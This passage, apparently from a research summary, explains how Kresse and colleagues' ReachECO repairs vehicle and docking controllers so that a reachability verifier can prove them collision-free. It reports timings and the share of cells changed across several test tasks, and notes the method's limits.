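1. The verifier follows boxes of possible states forward until one may become unsafe.
2. The program searches for another action in that box that avoids the danger.
3. If no action helps, it goes back one time step and looks for an earlier change that stays safe for one step longer, and so on.
4. The constraint solver picks one action per cell that satisfies all the requirements found so far, preferring actions close to the original ones.
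5. Verification resumes at the earliest step that the change affects.

The third step is needed because the mistake may occur many time steps before the collision. If a returned controller passes, it is safe up to the stated time limit, or forever if the set of reachable states stops growing. The program may also return "unknown".

On a cruise-control task behind a car at constant speed, the method repaired all five test controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. It took 19 seconds on average and changed 12.6 percent of the controller when given only the definition of a collision and full braking as the alternative action. When Kresse and colleagues also supplied the exact set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, it took 2 seconds and changed 8.2 percent. Retraining on failures found by a verifier also produced safe controllers when that set was supplied, but took 25 seconds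 and changed 97 percent. Retraining without that set never removed all the failures in simulation.

On a docking task that needed more than 850 time steps, one controller had failed in about a quarter of simulated runs. Repairing it took 65 minutes and changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 percent of the total. Another controller for the same task passed without changes.

The result for a simulated car steering around two obstacles is harder to interpret. The original controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs, but the verifier found a possible one at the third time step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed verification. Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that the repaired cells may reflect either rare real failures or the verifier's rough approximation of the car's motion. If the approximation was the cause, the repair changed a correct controller only to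 obtain a proof, which may be acceptable when the change is this small.

The repaired controller resembles one with a run-time guard, but its corrections are fixed in advance and the verifier checks them together with the original rule, so it needs no separate backup controller. The proof still depends on the starting states and the model of the machine. Kresse and colleagues tested only systems with few state variables.
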